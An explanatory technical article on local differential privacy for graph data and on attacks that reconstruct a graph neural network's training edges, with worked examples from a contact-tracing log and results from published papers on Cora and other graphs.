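# Local differential privacy for graph data and the reconstruction of training graphs

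## Graphs, graph neural networks and differential privacy

Under local differential privacy, each person adds random noise to their own data before sending it to anyone. Applied to a graph, such as a log of who has met whom, this lets a server train a machine-learning model on connections that it never learns exactly. *BLINK* (Zhu, Tan and Xiao, 2023) uses the example of a contact-tracing app. Phones log other phones nearby over Bluetooth, and a server trains a model on the logs to find people at high risk of infection. Users may be content to share their age or existing illnesses, but the contact log is more sensitive because it shows where people have been and with whom. Anyone who obtained it could find out, for example, that an employee has been meeting a journalist.

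Even if the server keeps the log secret, the trained model can reveal it. In a graph reconstruction attack, an attacker infers the connections from the model, its outputs or its internal representations. Under local differential privacy, the server never holds the true log, only a noisy version. The amount of noise affects both how much an attacker can still infer and how useful the model is.

### Graphs

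A graph consists of nodes and edges. In the contact log each person is a node, and an edge joins two people who have met. Some graphs have directed edges (one user follows another), but a meeting is mutual, so these edges are undirected. Suppose the log covers four people. A, B and C have all met one another, and D has met only C. The adjacency matrix of this graph has a row and a column for each person, with a 1 wherever two people have met:

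| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each row of the matrix is one person's neighbour list. C's list is 1, 1, 0, 1, and the number of 1s in it, three, is C's degree. Every undirected edge appears twice, so C's list and D's list both record that they have met.

Real graphs are much sparser than this one, meaning that they have a much smaller share of their possible edges. Researchers often test their methods on Cora, a citation graph in which the nodes are scientific papers and an edge joins two papers if one cites the other. Cora has 2,708 nodes and 5,278 edges, so each paper has about four neighbours on average. The 2,708 papers form about 3.67 million pairs, and edges connect only about 0.14% of them. Larger graphs tend to be sparser still, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the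 number of nodes and the number of edges grows more slowly. One of the graphs that Zhu and his co-authors use has 22,470 Facebook pages as nodes and 171,002 edges for mutual likes. Its average degree is about 15, compared with Cora's four, yet edges connect only 0.07% of its pairs.

Published edge counts for Cora differ. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026) counts each undirected edge once and reports 5,278. *Graph Neural Networks Need Cluster-Normalize-Activate Modules* (2024) lists 10,556, the number of 1s in the adjacency matrix, where each edge appears twice. Older papers give 5,429 citation links, probably because the raw list contains some pairs twice.

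### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network (GNN) represents each node as a list of numbers, which it computes in layers. Each layer first sums or averages the current lists of the node's neighbours. It then combines the result with the node's own list and transforms it, using weights learned in training.

The four people above are enough to show one layer at work. Let each person start with a single number, the count of symptoms they report. The layer averages each person's number with those of their neighbours and multiplies the average by a weight, here 2. (Real layers also apply a simple non-linear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, which changes nothing here.)

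| Person | Symptoms | Average over self and neighbours | Output | Output if C and D had never met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 2 | (2 + 1 + 3) / 3 = 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | (3 + 1 + 2 + 6) / 4 = 3 | 6 | 4 |
| D | 6 | (6 + 3) / 2 = 4.5 | 9 | 12 |

A and B report different symptoms but get identical outputs, because they have the same people around them. Deleting the edge between C and D changes the outputs of C and D but not those of A and B. With a second layer, the deletion would also change the outputs of A and B, because they would average in C's altered number. A node's output depends on everyone within two steps of it if there are two layers, and within three steps if there are three.

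Practical models replace the single number with a vector and the single weight with a matrix. The best-known design is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Its layer computes

h′ᵢ = σ( Σⱼ hⱼW / √((dᵢ + 1)(dⱼ + 1)) ),

where the sum runs over node i and its neighbours, h is a node's vector, d its degree, W the weight matrix and σ the non-linear function. The division keeps a node with hundreds of neighbours from drowning out the rest.

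The usual task is node classification. In the contact log this would mean labelling each person as high or low risk. In Cora it means assigning each paper to one of seven subject classes, given a vector of 1,433 features describing its words. Kipf and Welling trained a two-layer GCN using the features and citations of every paper but the labels of only 140, 20 per class. It classified 81.5% of 1,000 test papers correctly. Other models label whole graphs. In *Degree-Preserving Randomized Response for Graph Neural Networks under Local Differential Privacy*, Hidano and Murakami (2022) classify online discussion threads this way, treating each thread as a graph of who replied to whom.

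These few labels are enough because papers mostly cite papers on the same subject. The tendency of connected nodes to have similar features or labels is called homophily, and one measure of it is the share of edges that join nodes with the same label. That share is 81% in Cora, and between 74% and 93% in all seven graphs for which *GraphIP-Bench* reports it. Averaging over neighbours then cancels out much of what is peculiar to a single paper and keeps what papers on its subject have in common. When Zhu and colleagues took the links away from a GCN, its accuracy dropped significantly on several graphs. Homophily is common, but in Chameleon, a graph of linked web pages, only about 10% of a page's neighbours share its class on average. Strong homophily also helps an attacker, who can guess from two people's features alone that an edge probably joins them.

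A trained GNN still needs the graph for every prediction, because its weights describe how to combine neighbours but do not record who the neighbours are. In the table above, the weight is 2 in both output columns, and D's output is 9 or 12 depending only on whether D has met C. Khosla (2026), in *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks*, observed that in full-sized models with frozen weights, changing the edges supplied at prediction time can also alter the outputs significantly. This holds in both standard settings. In the transductive setting, which Kipf and Welling used, the whole graph is present during training and only some labels are missing. In the inductive setting, the model meets new nodes later, as a contact-tracing app would whenever somebody installs it. In either setting, a method that hides edges during training but uses the true ones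 for predictions can still leak them through its outputs. Hidano and Murakami have the server use the noisy graph for both training and prediction.

### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006 as a limit on how much the output of a randomised computation may depend on any one record. Call two datasets neighbouring if they differ in one record. A mechanism M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

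Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Any output would have been almost as likely if the one record had been different, so it is weak evidence about that record, however much the observer already knows about everybody else. ε is called the privacy budget. At ε = 0 the output is independent of the data and therefore useless. The two probabilities can differ by a factor of up to 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 148 at ε = 5.

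There is no agreed limit on ε. Hidano and Murakami consider 1 or 2 acceptable for many purposes and 5 or more unsuitable for most. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary statistics typically use values below 1, while deep learning often uses values up to 10. At 10, the permitted factor is about 22,000. This guarantees almost no privacy, and if such a model resists attack, it is because real attackers are weaker than the worst case the definition allows for.

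The definition does not specify what counts as one record. In a graph, a record could be a single entry in one neighbour list, an undirected edge, as in *PriDyG* (2026), or a person together with all their edges. The same ε gives very different guarantees in each case.

Many mechanisms satisfy only a weaker version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. This δ is roughly the probability that the guarantee fails. A mechanism that picks one of n people at random and publishes their data in full satisfies the weaker definition once δ exceeds 1/n, so a sensible δ is far smaller than 1/n.

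In central differential privacy, a trusted party holds the true data and adds noise to whatever it computes or releases. The operator of the contact-tracing app would store the real log and publish only noisy results. According to the US standards agency NIST, this model assumes that nobody can hack the server. Karmitsa and colleagues give reasons to doubt that assumption, including a 2018 software bug that exposed the data of 52.5 million Google+ users.

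Local differential privacy (LDP) moves the noise to the phone. Each person runs a randomising procedure R on their own record x and sends only the result, and the requirement is that for any two possible records x and x′

Pr[R(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(x′) ∈ S].

For neighbour lists, researchers usually require this only for two lists that differ in one entry. The person supplying the data doesn't have to trust anyone else. OpenDP's *The Local Model* notes that the protection holds even if someone intercepts the data in transit or the collector is the adversary. Google has used local mechanisms to collect browser settings from Chrome, and Apple has used them to learn which emoji people type.

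The oldest local mechanism is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. When asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether A has met B, A's phone reports the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 1, it reports the true answer with probability 2.718/3.718, or 0.73, and the false one with probability 0.27. A "yes" is then 0.73/0.27 = 2.7 times as likely if the true answer is yes as if it is no, which is exactly the factor e^ε that the definition permits. An observer who thought the meeting as likely as not, and who receives a "yes", should now put its probability at 73%, so A can still plausibly deny it.

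The lies average out across many people. If 600 of 1,000 people would truthfully answer yes, then on average 0.73 × 600 + 0.27 × 400, or about 546, will say yes. Because the two probabilities are known, the server can reverse this calculation to estimate the true count of 600, with a standard error of about 30 people.

### Noise, composition and post-processing

A trusted party can do much better on the same question. For a numerical result f(D) it can use the Laplace mechanism, which releases

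f(D) + Lap(Δ₁/ε).

Here Lap(b) is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation b√2, and Δ₁ is the sensitivity of f, the most that a change in one record can move the result (for a list of numbers, the sum of the absolute changes). One person's answer changes the count of yeses by at most 1, so at ε = 1 the trusted party adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.4, compared with an error of 30 for randomised response. The gap widens as more people take part, because the local error grows with the square root of their number while the central noise stays the same. Local collection therefore needs many more users to give a useful result, and real deployments often compensate with a high ε, according to the privacy blog Ted is writing things. A phone can also add Laplace noise locally. One edge changes a person's degree by 1, so adding Lap(1/ε) to the degree before sending it gives ε-differential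 privacy for that edge.

The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise and gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy. For ε below 1 a sufficient standard deviation is

σ = Δ₂ √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

where Δ₂ measures the largest possible change as a straight-line distance. It suits long vectors, for which Δ₂ is usually much smaller than Δ₁. If a GNN sums neighbours' vectors of length at most 1, for example, removing one undirected edge changes the sums at both of its ends by at most 1 each, so Δ₂ is √2 however many numbers the vectors contain.

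Privacy losses add up. By sequential composition, mechanisms with budgets ε₁, …, εₖ that use the same data together satisfy differential privacy with

ε = ε₁ + … + εₖ,

and their δs add in the same way. Suppose the app asked A's phone the same question nine times at ε = 1, with fresh randomness each time. The total budget would be 9, and the majority of the nine answers would be right about 93% of the time. For many steps with a small ε each, a sharper theorem brings the growth down to roughly the square root of the number of steps, in exchange for a slightly larger δ. If the mechanisms work on separate parts of the data that share no records, parallel composition applies and the total is only the largest of the budgets, ε = max(ε₁, …, εₖ).

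The post-processing rule states that if a mechanism M is ε-differentially private, then so is f(M(D)) for any function f that does not use the true data again. *GAP* (2022), a mechanism for GNNs under central differential privacy, relies on this rule for predictions in the transductive setting, where it reuses noisy sums stored during training and so needs no additional privacy budget. For a new graph it has to add fresh noise, but the total budget does not increase, by parallel composition, because the new graph does not overlap with the old one.

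The post-processing rule covers even more under local privacy. Once the phones have sent their randomised neighbour lists, the server can clean up the noisy graph, train any model on it and answer any number of queries, and the original ε still covers all of it. An attacker who studies the finished model is also only post-processing. The rule stops applying as soon as a step uses the true data again. If the app later fetched a user's real contacts from the phone to improve a prediction and sent the result to the server, that would be a new release that needed its own noise and privacy budget.

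## How a training graph is reconstructed from a model

A graph reconstruction attack starts from a finished model. The attacker has some access to the model f and some other knowledge K, and looks for the graph that best fits both. Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homophily*, write the attacker's guess as

Â = argmax S(A′; f, K),

where A′ runs over the possible adjacency matrices and S is a score that the attacker hopes will be highest for the true graph. Attacks differ mainly in how they compute S. Nobody can simply try every graph: Cora's 3.67 million pairs of papers allow 2 to the power of 3.67 million different graphs.

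### What the attacker sees

The weakest attackers see only predictions. They name a node, and the server returns a probability for each class, such as 80% high risk and 20% low risk. Other attackers see embeddings, the vectors that the GNN's layers compute for each node. Companies pass embeddings to other services for search or recommendation, and two companies that train a model together may exchange them while one keeps its graph secret. The strongest attackers have the model's weights, so they can run their own copy on any graph they like. Security researchers call this white-box access, while an attacker who can only send queries has black-box access.

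Many attackers also have the node features, often legitimately. *LINKTELLER* (Wu, Long and colleagues, 2021) describes an internet company in which one division records who interacts with whom and another records what each user does. Privacy rules forbid copying the interaction data, so the first division trains a GNN on both kinds of data and lets the second division query it. The second division has every user's features and can submit altered ones to see how the model's output changes.

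Some attacks assume the attacker knows still more, such as part of the true graph or the number of edges in it. In *Rethinking Generative Reconstruction Attacks against Graph Neural Network Models*, Keji and Dibbo (2026) assume the attacker has molecules or proteins similar to the private ones. They train a generator on these and judge its output by overall resemblance, which doesn't show how many true edges it recovers.

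### Similarity attacks

A GNN averages each node with its neighbours, so connected nodes tend to end up with similar outputs. In a similarity attack, the attacker compares the outputs of every pair of nodes and predicts an edge wherever the similarity exceeds a threshold. For vectors the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(hᵤ, hᵥ) = hᵤ · hᵥ / (‖hᵤ‖ ‖hᵥ‖).

Each of the four people in the contact log has one output (4 for A, 4 for B, 6 for C and 9 for D), so similarity here means a small difference between two people's outputs.

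| Pair | Have they met? | Difference in symptoms | Difference in output | Difference in output if C and D had never met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | yes | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A and C | yes | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C and D | yes | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| B and D | no | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| A and D | no | 5 | 5 | 8 |

The attacker can recover all four edges, with no false ones, by predicting a meeting whenever two outputs differ by less than 4. If C and D had never met, the same rule would still produce the correct graph, with D unconnected.

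In this log, people who have met tend to have similar symptoms (homophily), so an attacker could rank the pairs in much the same order from symptoms alone and guess a good part of the graph without the model. But C and D differ by three symptoms whether or not they have met, so the attacker can tell whether they have only from the model's outputs.

### Why sparse graphs leak and dense ones resist

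The example suggests that similarity attacks depend on homophily. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *On provable privacy vulnerabilities of graph representations*, proved that they do not. Their attacker sees embeddings but neither features nor weights. The features in their theorem are pure random noise, unrelated to the edges. The graph is random and sparse, with fewer than C₁ log n expected neighbours for each of its n nodes, and the GNN has L layers that average over neighbours without a non-linear function. If the feature vectors are long enough and the weight matrix does not stretch some directions far more than others, then some threshold exists at which, with probability at least 1 − 2/n², the attack misses no edge at all and

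false positive rate ≤ (C₂ log n)^(2L) / n.

The false positive rate is the share of unconnected pairs that the attacker wrongly predicts are connected, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The bound shrinks towards zero as the graph grows. It also implies an AUC of at least 1 − (C₂ log n)^(2L)/n. The AUC is the probability that an attack scores a random true edge above a random non-edge, and random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

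Noise can reveal edges because averaging copies each node's noise into its neighbours' vectors. Two long vectors of independent random numbers are almost perpendicular, so their cosine is close to 0. If a single layer averages each node's vector with those of its neighbours, a node with four neighbours gets an average of five vectors. When two such nodes are connected, each appears in the other's average, so the averages share at least two of their five vectors and their cosine is at least about 2/5. When the nodes are not connected, the cosine is about 1/5 if they have one common neighbour and close to 0 if they have none.

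The fingerprints need to be long to be distinctive. In experiments on random graphs of up to 1,000 nodes, Wu, Fang and colleagues found that the attack was nearly perfect only with many features and few layers, since extra layers blend the nodes' vectors together. The theorem requires the number of features to be well above (C₂ log n)^(6L+2) log n, which is far more than any real model has. For a two-layer GNN on a graph of Cora's size, this bound is about 30 trillion even with C₂ set to 1, whereas Cora has 1,433 features. They regard the requirement as a by-product of their proof. The theorem explains why the attack doesn't need homophily, but the evidence that practical models are vulnerable comes from the experiments.

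Their second theorem concerns dense graphs that fall into K equal groups. Two members of the same group are connected with probability p, which stays fixed as the graph grows, and members of different groups with probability q. For any fixed threshold, at least one of these holds with high probability, again given long enough feature vectors:

- the false positive rate is at least (1 − p)/2K and the attack misses at least a share q/2 of the edges;
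- the false positive rate is at least (1 − p)/2K + (1 − q)/2;
- the attack misses at least a share p/2K + q/2 of the edges.

With three groups, p = 0.3 and q = 0.05, the values used in the experiments, the attacker must either both accept at least 12% of the unconnected pairs as edges and miss at least 2.5% of the real edges, or accept at least 59% of the unconnected pairs, or miss at least 7.5% of the real edges. These minimum error rates are modest, but they don't fall as the graph grows.

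The fingerprints also explain this result. In such a graph with 999 nodes, each node has about 133 neighbours, and two nodes in the same group share about 32 of them, give or take five. An edge between the two adds only two more shared ingredients, too few to stand out from that variation. The attacker can therefore learn which nodes belong to the same group, but not which of them are connected. However, the theorem covers only similarity attacks, and other attacks do work on dense graphs.

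### What the model adds to a good guess

Wu, Fang and colleagues ran the similarity attack on eight real graphs. They also ran it on the node features alone, which shows how much of the graph could be guessed without the model. The table gives the AUC for the features and for the embeddings of a two-layer GCN, before and after training.

| Graph | Features alone | Untrained GCN | Trained GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
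| Cora | 80.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| Citeseer | 87.4% | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Pubmed | 87.6% | 99.7% | 89.2% |
| Reddit | 95.9% | 97.3% | 95.1% |
| Products | 52.0% | 99.6% | 94.5% |
| Chameleon | 55.2% | 87.9% | 82.3% |
| Squirrel | 46.2% | 87.3% | 79.4% |
| Actor | 44.7% | 87.1% | 78.5% |

On Products, a graph of Amazon goods, the features are almost useless to the attacker, and the trained model reveals nearly all the edges. On Cora, the features alone give the attacker an AUC of 80.3%, and the model adds the rest. On Reddit, the attacker would do slightly better to ignore the model and compare the features. Even if a defence hid all of Reddit's edges from the model, an attacker with the features would still have an AUC of 95.9%. A defence should therefore be judged by how close it brings the attack to the features-only AUC in the first column, not to 50%. This comparison is different for an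 attacker without the features, because the embeddings then also supply the features' information.

The untrained model leaks more than the trained one on all eight graphs. Its weights are random, so the leak comes from averaging over the true edges, not from memorisation during training. Wu, Fang and colleagues suggest that training makes the weight matrix more lopsided, which blurs the embeddings. Zhou and colleagues found that leakage from a GCN trained on Cora rose and then fell during training, while accuracy kept improving.

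Zhou and colleagues also compared how much different sources reveal, and their figures are much lower. For a trained GCN on Cora, they report an AUC of 77% from the hidden layers, 71% from the predictions, 78% from the features and 82% from the true class labels alone. They scored pairs by the dot product hᵤ · hᵥ, which favours nodes with long vectors, and their embeddings had 16 numbers per node where Wu, Fang and colleagues used 128. These two differences probably account for most of the gap between 77% and 97.8%. A low AUC can therefore reflect a crude attack rather than a safe model. Averaging the scores from features and labels raised the AUC to 85%, but adding the hidden layers to the average did not raise it further.

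Even an AUC below 50% can be informative. On Texas, a small graph of web pages where only 13% of edges join pages of the same class, the predictions gave an AUC of 27%. An attacker who knows that linked pages tend to differ can reverse the ranking and get 73%.

### Influence attacks

Instead of comparing outputs, an attacker can change one node's features and check which other outputs move. LinkTeller, the attack of Wu, Long and colleagues, begins with a query that uses the true features of all n nodes and returns a table of predictions P. The attacker then multiplies the features of one node v by 1 + Δ, for some small Δ, and queries again to get P′. The influence of v on another node u is the length of u's row in

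(P′ − P) / Δ.

The attacker repeats this for every v, sorts all the pairs by influence, and predicts an edge for the top k̂ · n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Here k̂ is a guess at the graph's density, which is the share of pairs with an edge.

Suppose the attacker raises D's symptoms in the contact log by 10%, from 6 to 6.6. C's average rises from 3 to 3.15 and C's output from 6 to 6.3, so the influence is 0.3/0.1 = 3. The outputs of A and B do not change. This shows that D has met C and nobody else, and the inference does not depend on whether C and D have similar symptoms.

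Wu, Long and colleagues proved that influence in a GCN reaches only as many steps as the model has layers. With one layer, if changing one node's features changes another node's output, the two share an edge. With two layers, the neighbours of neighbours respond as well. They usually respond less than direct neighbours, but this depends on the features and the learned weights, and no theorem guarantees it. The attacker therefore has to rank the pairs by influence and decide how many to count as edges.

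The test of the attack used a GCN trained on friendships in the Spanish part of the streaming site Twitch and queried on 500 random users from the Russian part. Precision is the share of predicted edges that exist, and recall is the share of real edges the attacker finds.

| Attacker's guess at the density | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the true value | 95.1% | 26.0% |
| Half | 87.9% | 48.1% |
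| Correct | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| Double | 43.5% | 95.0% |
| Four times | 22.5% | 98.1% |

Guessing the wrong density mostly trades precision against recall. The ranking is good, so an attacker who wants a few reliable edges can guess a low density. A similarity attack, which compares the users' predictions, found almost no true edges in the same test. LinkTeller did even better on a graph of interacting proteins, with a precision of 89.5% and a recall of 91.9% at the correct density. It did poorly on the photo-sharing graph Flickr, where precision among well-connected nodes was only 15% even with the lowest guess.

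The Russian friendships are not training data, since the model first used them when answering the queries. LinkTeller recovers whichever graph the server uses to make predictions. In the transductive setting, this is the training graph, and Wu, Long and colleagues found that LinkTeller also outperformed similarity-based attacks there, on the Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed datasets.

The attacker needs a fresh query for each node and permission to submit altered features. A server could watch for repeated queries about the same people with slightly different features, or limit the number of queries, though neither is sure to stop the attack. A server that stores the features itself and accepts only names would block this version. But a related attack, Link-Infiltrator, adds malicious nodes to the graph and measures how the predictions for real nodes change. In a contact-tracing app, the malicious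 nodes could be phones that the attacker carries.

### Optimisation attacks

An attacker who has the weights can test a guessed graph by running the model on it. Suppose that in the contact log the attacker knows everyone's symptoms, the weight 2 and the four outputs. D's output of 9 means an average of 4.5, which is only possible if D's 6 symptoms are averaged with C's 3. C's output means an average of 3, and since C has met D, this requires A and B as well. A's output fits whether or not A has met B, because (1 + 3)/2 and (1 + 2 + 3)/3 both equal 2. B's output shows that they have met, since without A the average for B would be 2.5. Of the 64 possible graphs on four people, only the true one produces these outputs.

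For larger graphs, the attacker replaces each 0 or 1 in the adjacency matrix with a number between 0 and 1. They run the model on this graph, measure how far the result is from what they have observed, and adjust all the entries slightly to reduce the difference, as one would adjust weights when training a neural network. After enough repetitions, they round each entry to 0 or 1.

According to Zhou and colleagues, GraphMI, a white-box attack from 2021, searches for a graph on which the model's predictions match the nodes' known labels. It needs the model's weights and the nodes' features and labels, but not their embeddings. Many different graphs can lead to the same correct labels, so the labels give only limited guidance about which graph was used in training. The method also favours edges between nodes with similar predictions, which misleads it on graphs like Texas, where connected nodes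 often have different labels.

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues introduced MC-GRA, which compares the candidate graph with the true one at every layer that the attacker can observe. Leaving out the weights on the terms, its score is

S(A′) = Σ d(Hₗ, H′ₗ) + d(Ŷ, Ŷ′) + d(Y, Ŷ′) − R(A′).

Here Hₗ and Ŷ are the model's embeddings at layer l and its predictions, both computed on the true graph. H′ₗ and Ŷ′ are the same quantities for the candidate graph, and Y holds the true labels. The function d measures how strongly two sets of vectors depend on each other. R penalises entries near 0.5, so that each edge ends up clearly present or absent. If the attacker lacks the labels or some of the embeddings, the attack omits the corresponding terms.

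Informative features can reproduce the observed outputs with almost any candidate graph, in which case the search reveals little about the edges. MC-GRA adds random noise to the candidate edges and any features to make such solutions less stable. The 2026 extension, MC-GRA+, also favors edges between nodes whose predicted classes differ. This suits graphs where most links connect different classes, provided the model predicts the classes reasonably well. Across nine graphs, Zhou and colleagues report higher AUCs than GraphMI's, with the largest relative gains where homophily is weak. The amount of computation grows quickly with graph size because each round normally handles a full matrix of node pairs. For the Facebook graph with 22,470 pages, this matrix has about 505 million entries.

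### How much of the graph comes back

On a sparse graph, an attack can have an AUC close to 100% even when most of the edges it predicts are false. Cora has 5,278 edges and 3.66 million unconnected pairs of nodes. An attack that finds 95% of the edges and wrongly accepts 1% of the unconnected pairs, which corresponds to an AUC of about 97%, returns 5,014 true edges and 36,600 false ones, so 88% of its predicted edges are wrong.

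The sparse-graph theorem has the same weakness. A false positive rate of (C₂ log n)^(2L)/n tends to zero, but every node has almost n possible false neighbours, so under this bound each node can have about (C₂ log n)^(2L) false edges and at most about C₁ log n true ones. The guarantee can therefore hold even when the reconstructed graph has more false edges than true ones, and the ratio of false to true edges can grow with n. The attack may do better than its guarantee, but the AUC alone is not enough to establish that.

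Fu and Chen (2025), in *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks*, use a stricter measure, topology leakage. It is the number of edges that the true graph E and the reconstructed graph E′ have in common, divided by the number of edges that appear in either:

leakage = |E ∩ E′| / |E ∪ E′|.

False edges now count against the attacker as heavily as missed ones. The attack above has an AUC of 97% but a leakage of 12%.

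Fu and Chen's attacker can send unlimited queries and sees only predictions, but knows all the nodes, their features and the exact number of edges in the target. The attacker ranks the pairs of nodes and keeps as many of the top pairs as the target has edges. Fu and Chen tried three attacks, which used the similarity of the pair's predictions, a trained classifier, and influence as measured by Link-Infiltrator. Most of their targets were groups of 100 nodes within a larger graph, but they also attacked three whole graphs. The table shows the leakage from an unprotected two-layer GCN. It omits the classifier because it did about as well as similarity or somewhat worse.

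| Graph | Similarity, 100 nodes | Influence, 100 nodes | Similarity, whole graph | Influence, whole graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 28.1% | 100% | 10.8% | 100% |
| Citeseer | 17.3% | 100% | 11.1% | 100% |
| LastFM | 25.0% | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| Emory | 17.6% | 100% | 7.1% | 100% |

A leakage of 100% means that the influence attack ranked every true edge above every other pair. It did so even on Emory, a social network whose members average 166 connections each, so density does not protect against this kind of attack. Leakage was a little lower with other GNN designs in some cases. With GraphSAGE, which treats a node's own vector separately from its neighbours' vectors, leakage under the influence attack was 83% on the Cora targets and 95% on the Emory targets.

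These figures depend heavily on the attacker knowing the exact edge count. An attacker with the same perfect ranking who believed the graph had twice as many edges would fill the second half of the list with false edges, and the leakage would fall to 50%. Fu and Chen argue that edge counts are often public for large social networks. This is plausible for a whole network, but less so for a particular group of 100 people.

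The small targets also make the similarity attack look more effective than it is. Fu and Chen chose each group by starting from one node and following edges outwards, so the group is connected and much denser than the graph around it. A connected group of 100 nodes has at least 99 edges among its 4,950 pairs, or 2%, compared with 0.14% in Cora as a whole. Fu and Chen report that a leakage of about 12% on the groups from Emory is already close to random guessing, so 17.6% is a modest result.

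StealLink, the similarity attack on which Fu and Chen based theirs, looks much less successful when measured on the whole Cora graph than on a balanced sample of pairs. In their test with 500 connected and 500 unconnected pairs, it classified 84.9% correctly. On the full graph, where unconnected pairs outnumber edges by almost 700 to one, the leakage was 10.8%. The reconstructed graph has as many edges as the true one, so this means about one predicted edge in five is real. Its communities barely matched the true ones, scoring 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

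A one-in-five chance that a given pair is linked is still a serious leak, because a random pair of papers in Cora has only a 0.14% chance of a link. With a similar success rate on a contact log, an employer looking for the journalist's source would need to question only about five people.

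## What is hidden: one edge, one relationship or one person

An employee who has met a journalist may need to hide one contact, while someone who attends a support group may need to hide a dozen, and perhaps also how many there are. The same ε can protect these two people very differently, depending on which two versions of the data must produce similar reports.

### One entry in one list

Edge LDP, which Qin and colleagues introduced in 2017, covers one bit of one person's neighbour list. Let Rᵢ be the randomising procedure on person i's phone. It satisfies ε-edge LDP if, for any two neighbour lists a and a′ that differ in one bit and every set S of possible reports,

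Pr[Rᵢ(a) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Rᵢ(a′) ∈ S].

In the four-person contact log, C has met A, B and D. Suppose C's phone applies randomised response to each entry at ε = 1 and reports that C has met A and D but not B. The probability of this report is 0.73 × 0.27 × 0.73, or 0.144. If C had never met D, it would be 0.73 × 0.27 × 0.27, or 0.053. The entries for A and B contribute the same factors in both cases, so the ratio of the two probabilities is e^ε, as it is for a single answer.

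### One relationship

D's phone also has an entry for that meeting, and edge LDP treats the two entries as separate secrets. Imola, Murakami and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Locally Differentially Private Analysis of Graph Statistics*, therefore introduced relationship DP, which covers all the reports together. For any two graphs that differ in one undirected edge, with neighbour lists a₁, …, aₙ and a′₁, …, a′ₙ, it requires

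Pr[(R₁(a₁), …, Rₙ(aₙ)) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[(R₁(a′₁), …, Rₙ(a′ₙ)) ∈ S].

Deleting the edge between C and D changes one bit in C's list and one in D's. If each phone satisfies ε-edge LDP, each change alters the probability of any set of reports by a factor of at most e^ε. Together they can alter it by a factor of e^(2ε), so ε-edge LDP guarantees only 2ε-relationship DP. At ε = 1, two reports of a meeting are 7.4 times as likely if C and D have met as if they have not. An observer who started at even odds should be 88% sure that they have met, compared with 73% after one report.

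Imola and colleagues avoid the doubling by numbering the users and having each phone report only on people with lower numbers. D's phone reports on A, B and C, while A's phone reports on nobody. Each edge then affects a single bit, so ε-edge LDP gives ε-relationship DP. This also uses the privacy budget better. With a total budget of 1 for the relationship, one report at ε = 1 is right 73% of the time. Two reports at ε = 0.5 often disagree, and a server that picks at random when they do is right only 62% of the time.

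Similar names in the literature can refer to different guarantees. *Practical and Accurate Local Edge Differentially Private Graph Algorithms* (2025) uses "local edge differential privacy" for a guarantee in which the privacy losses for each undirected edge must sum to at most ε, so ε is the budget for the whole relationship. An ε of 1 there can therefore be twice as strict as an ε of 1 for edge LDP.

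Relationship DP also requires some trust in other people. If D publishes a true list of contacts, everyone learns that D has met C, however much noise C's phone adds. The damage is limited because only one edge can join two people. *Communication-Efficient Triangle Counting under Local Differential Privacy* (2021) concludes that each friend who breaks the protocol puts one of a user's edges at risk. Under central differential privacy, a dishonest server could expose all of the user's edges.

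Hidano and Murakami consider a network where this happens routinely, because some users choose to make their friend lists public while others send noisy ones. Together, the reports do not satisfy relationship DP for any finite ε. Edges between two private users remain protected, but if a private user has ten public friends, those friends' lists reveal ten of the user's edges.

### One person

A person's contacts can together reveal something that no single contact does. *Local Node Differential Privacy* (Raskhodnikova, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of inferring someone's sexual orientation from their connections on a social network. Node DP addresses this by requiring similar outputs for any two graphs that differ only in one person's edges, however many of those edges differ.

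An edge mechanism gives some protection to a whole person through group privacy. If changing one bit alters the probability of a report by at most a factor of e^ε, then changing k bits one after another alters it by at most a factor of e^(kε). The mechanism therefore hides the difference between a person's d edges and no edges with a privacy parameter of dε. The table covers the case where only one phone reports each pair. If both do, the privacy parameters in the first row double.

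| | Person with 4 edges | Person with 100 edges |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget at ε = 1 per edge | 4 | 100 |
| Factor this permits | 55 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ |
| ε per edge for a total budget of 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Chance of a true answer at that ε | 56% | 50.25% |

These factors are worst cases, reached only when every randomised answer is true. At ε = 1, about 73 of the 100 answers would be true and 27 false. The false ones cancel 27 of the true ones, which leaves a factor of e^46, or about 10²⁰. Anyone comparing "these 100 contacts" with "no contacts" would still be almost certain which is correct. For the person with four edges, the most likely result is three true answers and one false one, which gives a factor of 7.4.

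Full node DP is even stricter, because it also covers swapping one set of contacts for another. Replacing four contacts with four different people changes eight bits. In a graph of 2,708 people, changing one person's contact list could alter as many as 2,707 bits, so group privacy guarantees node DP only at 2,707ε.

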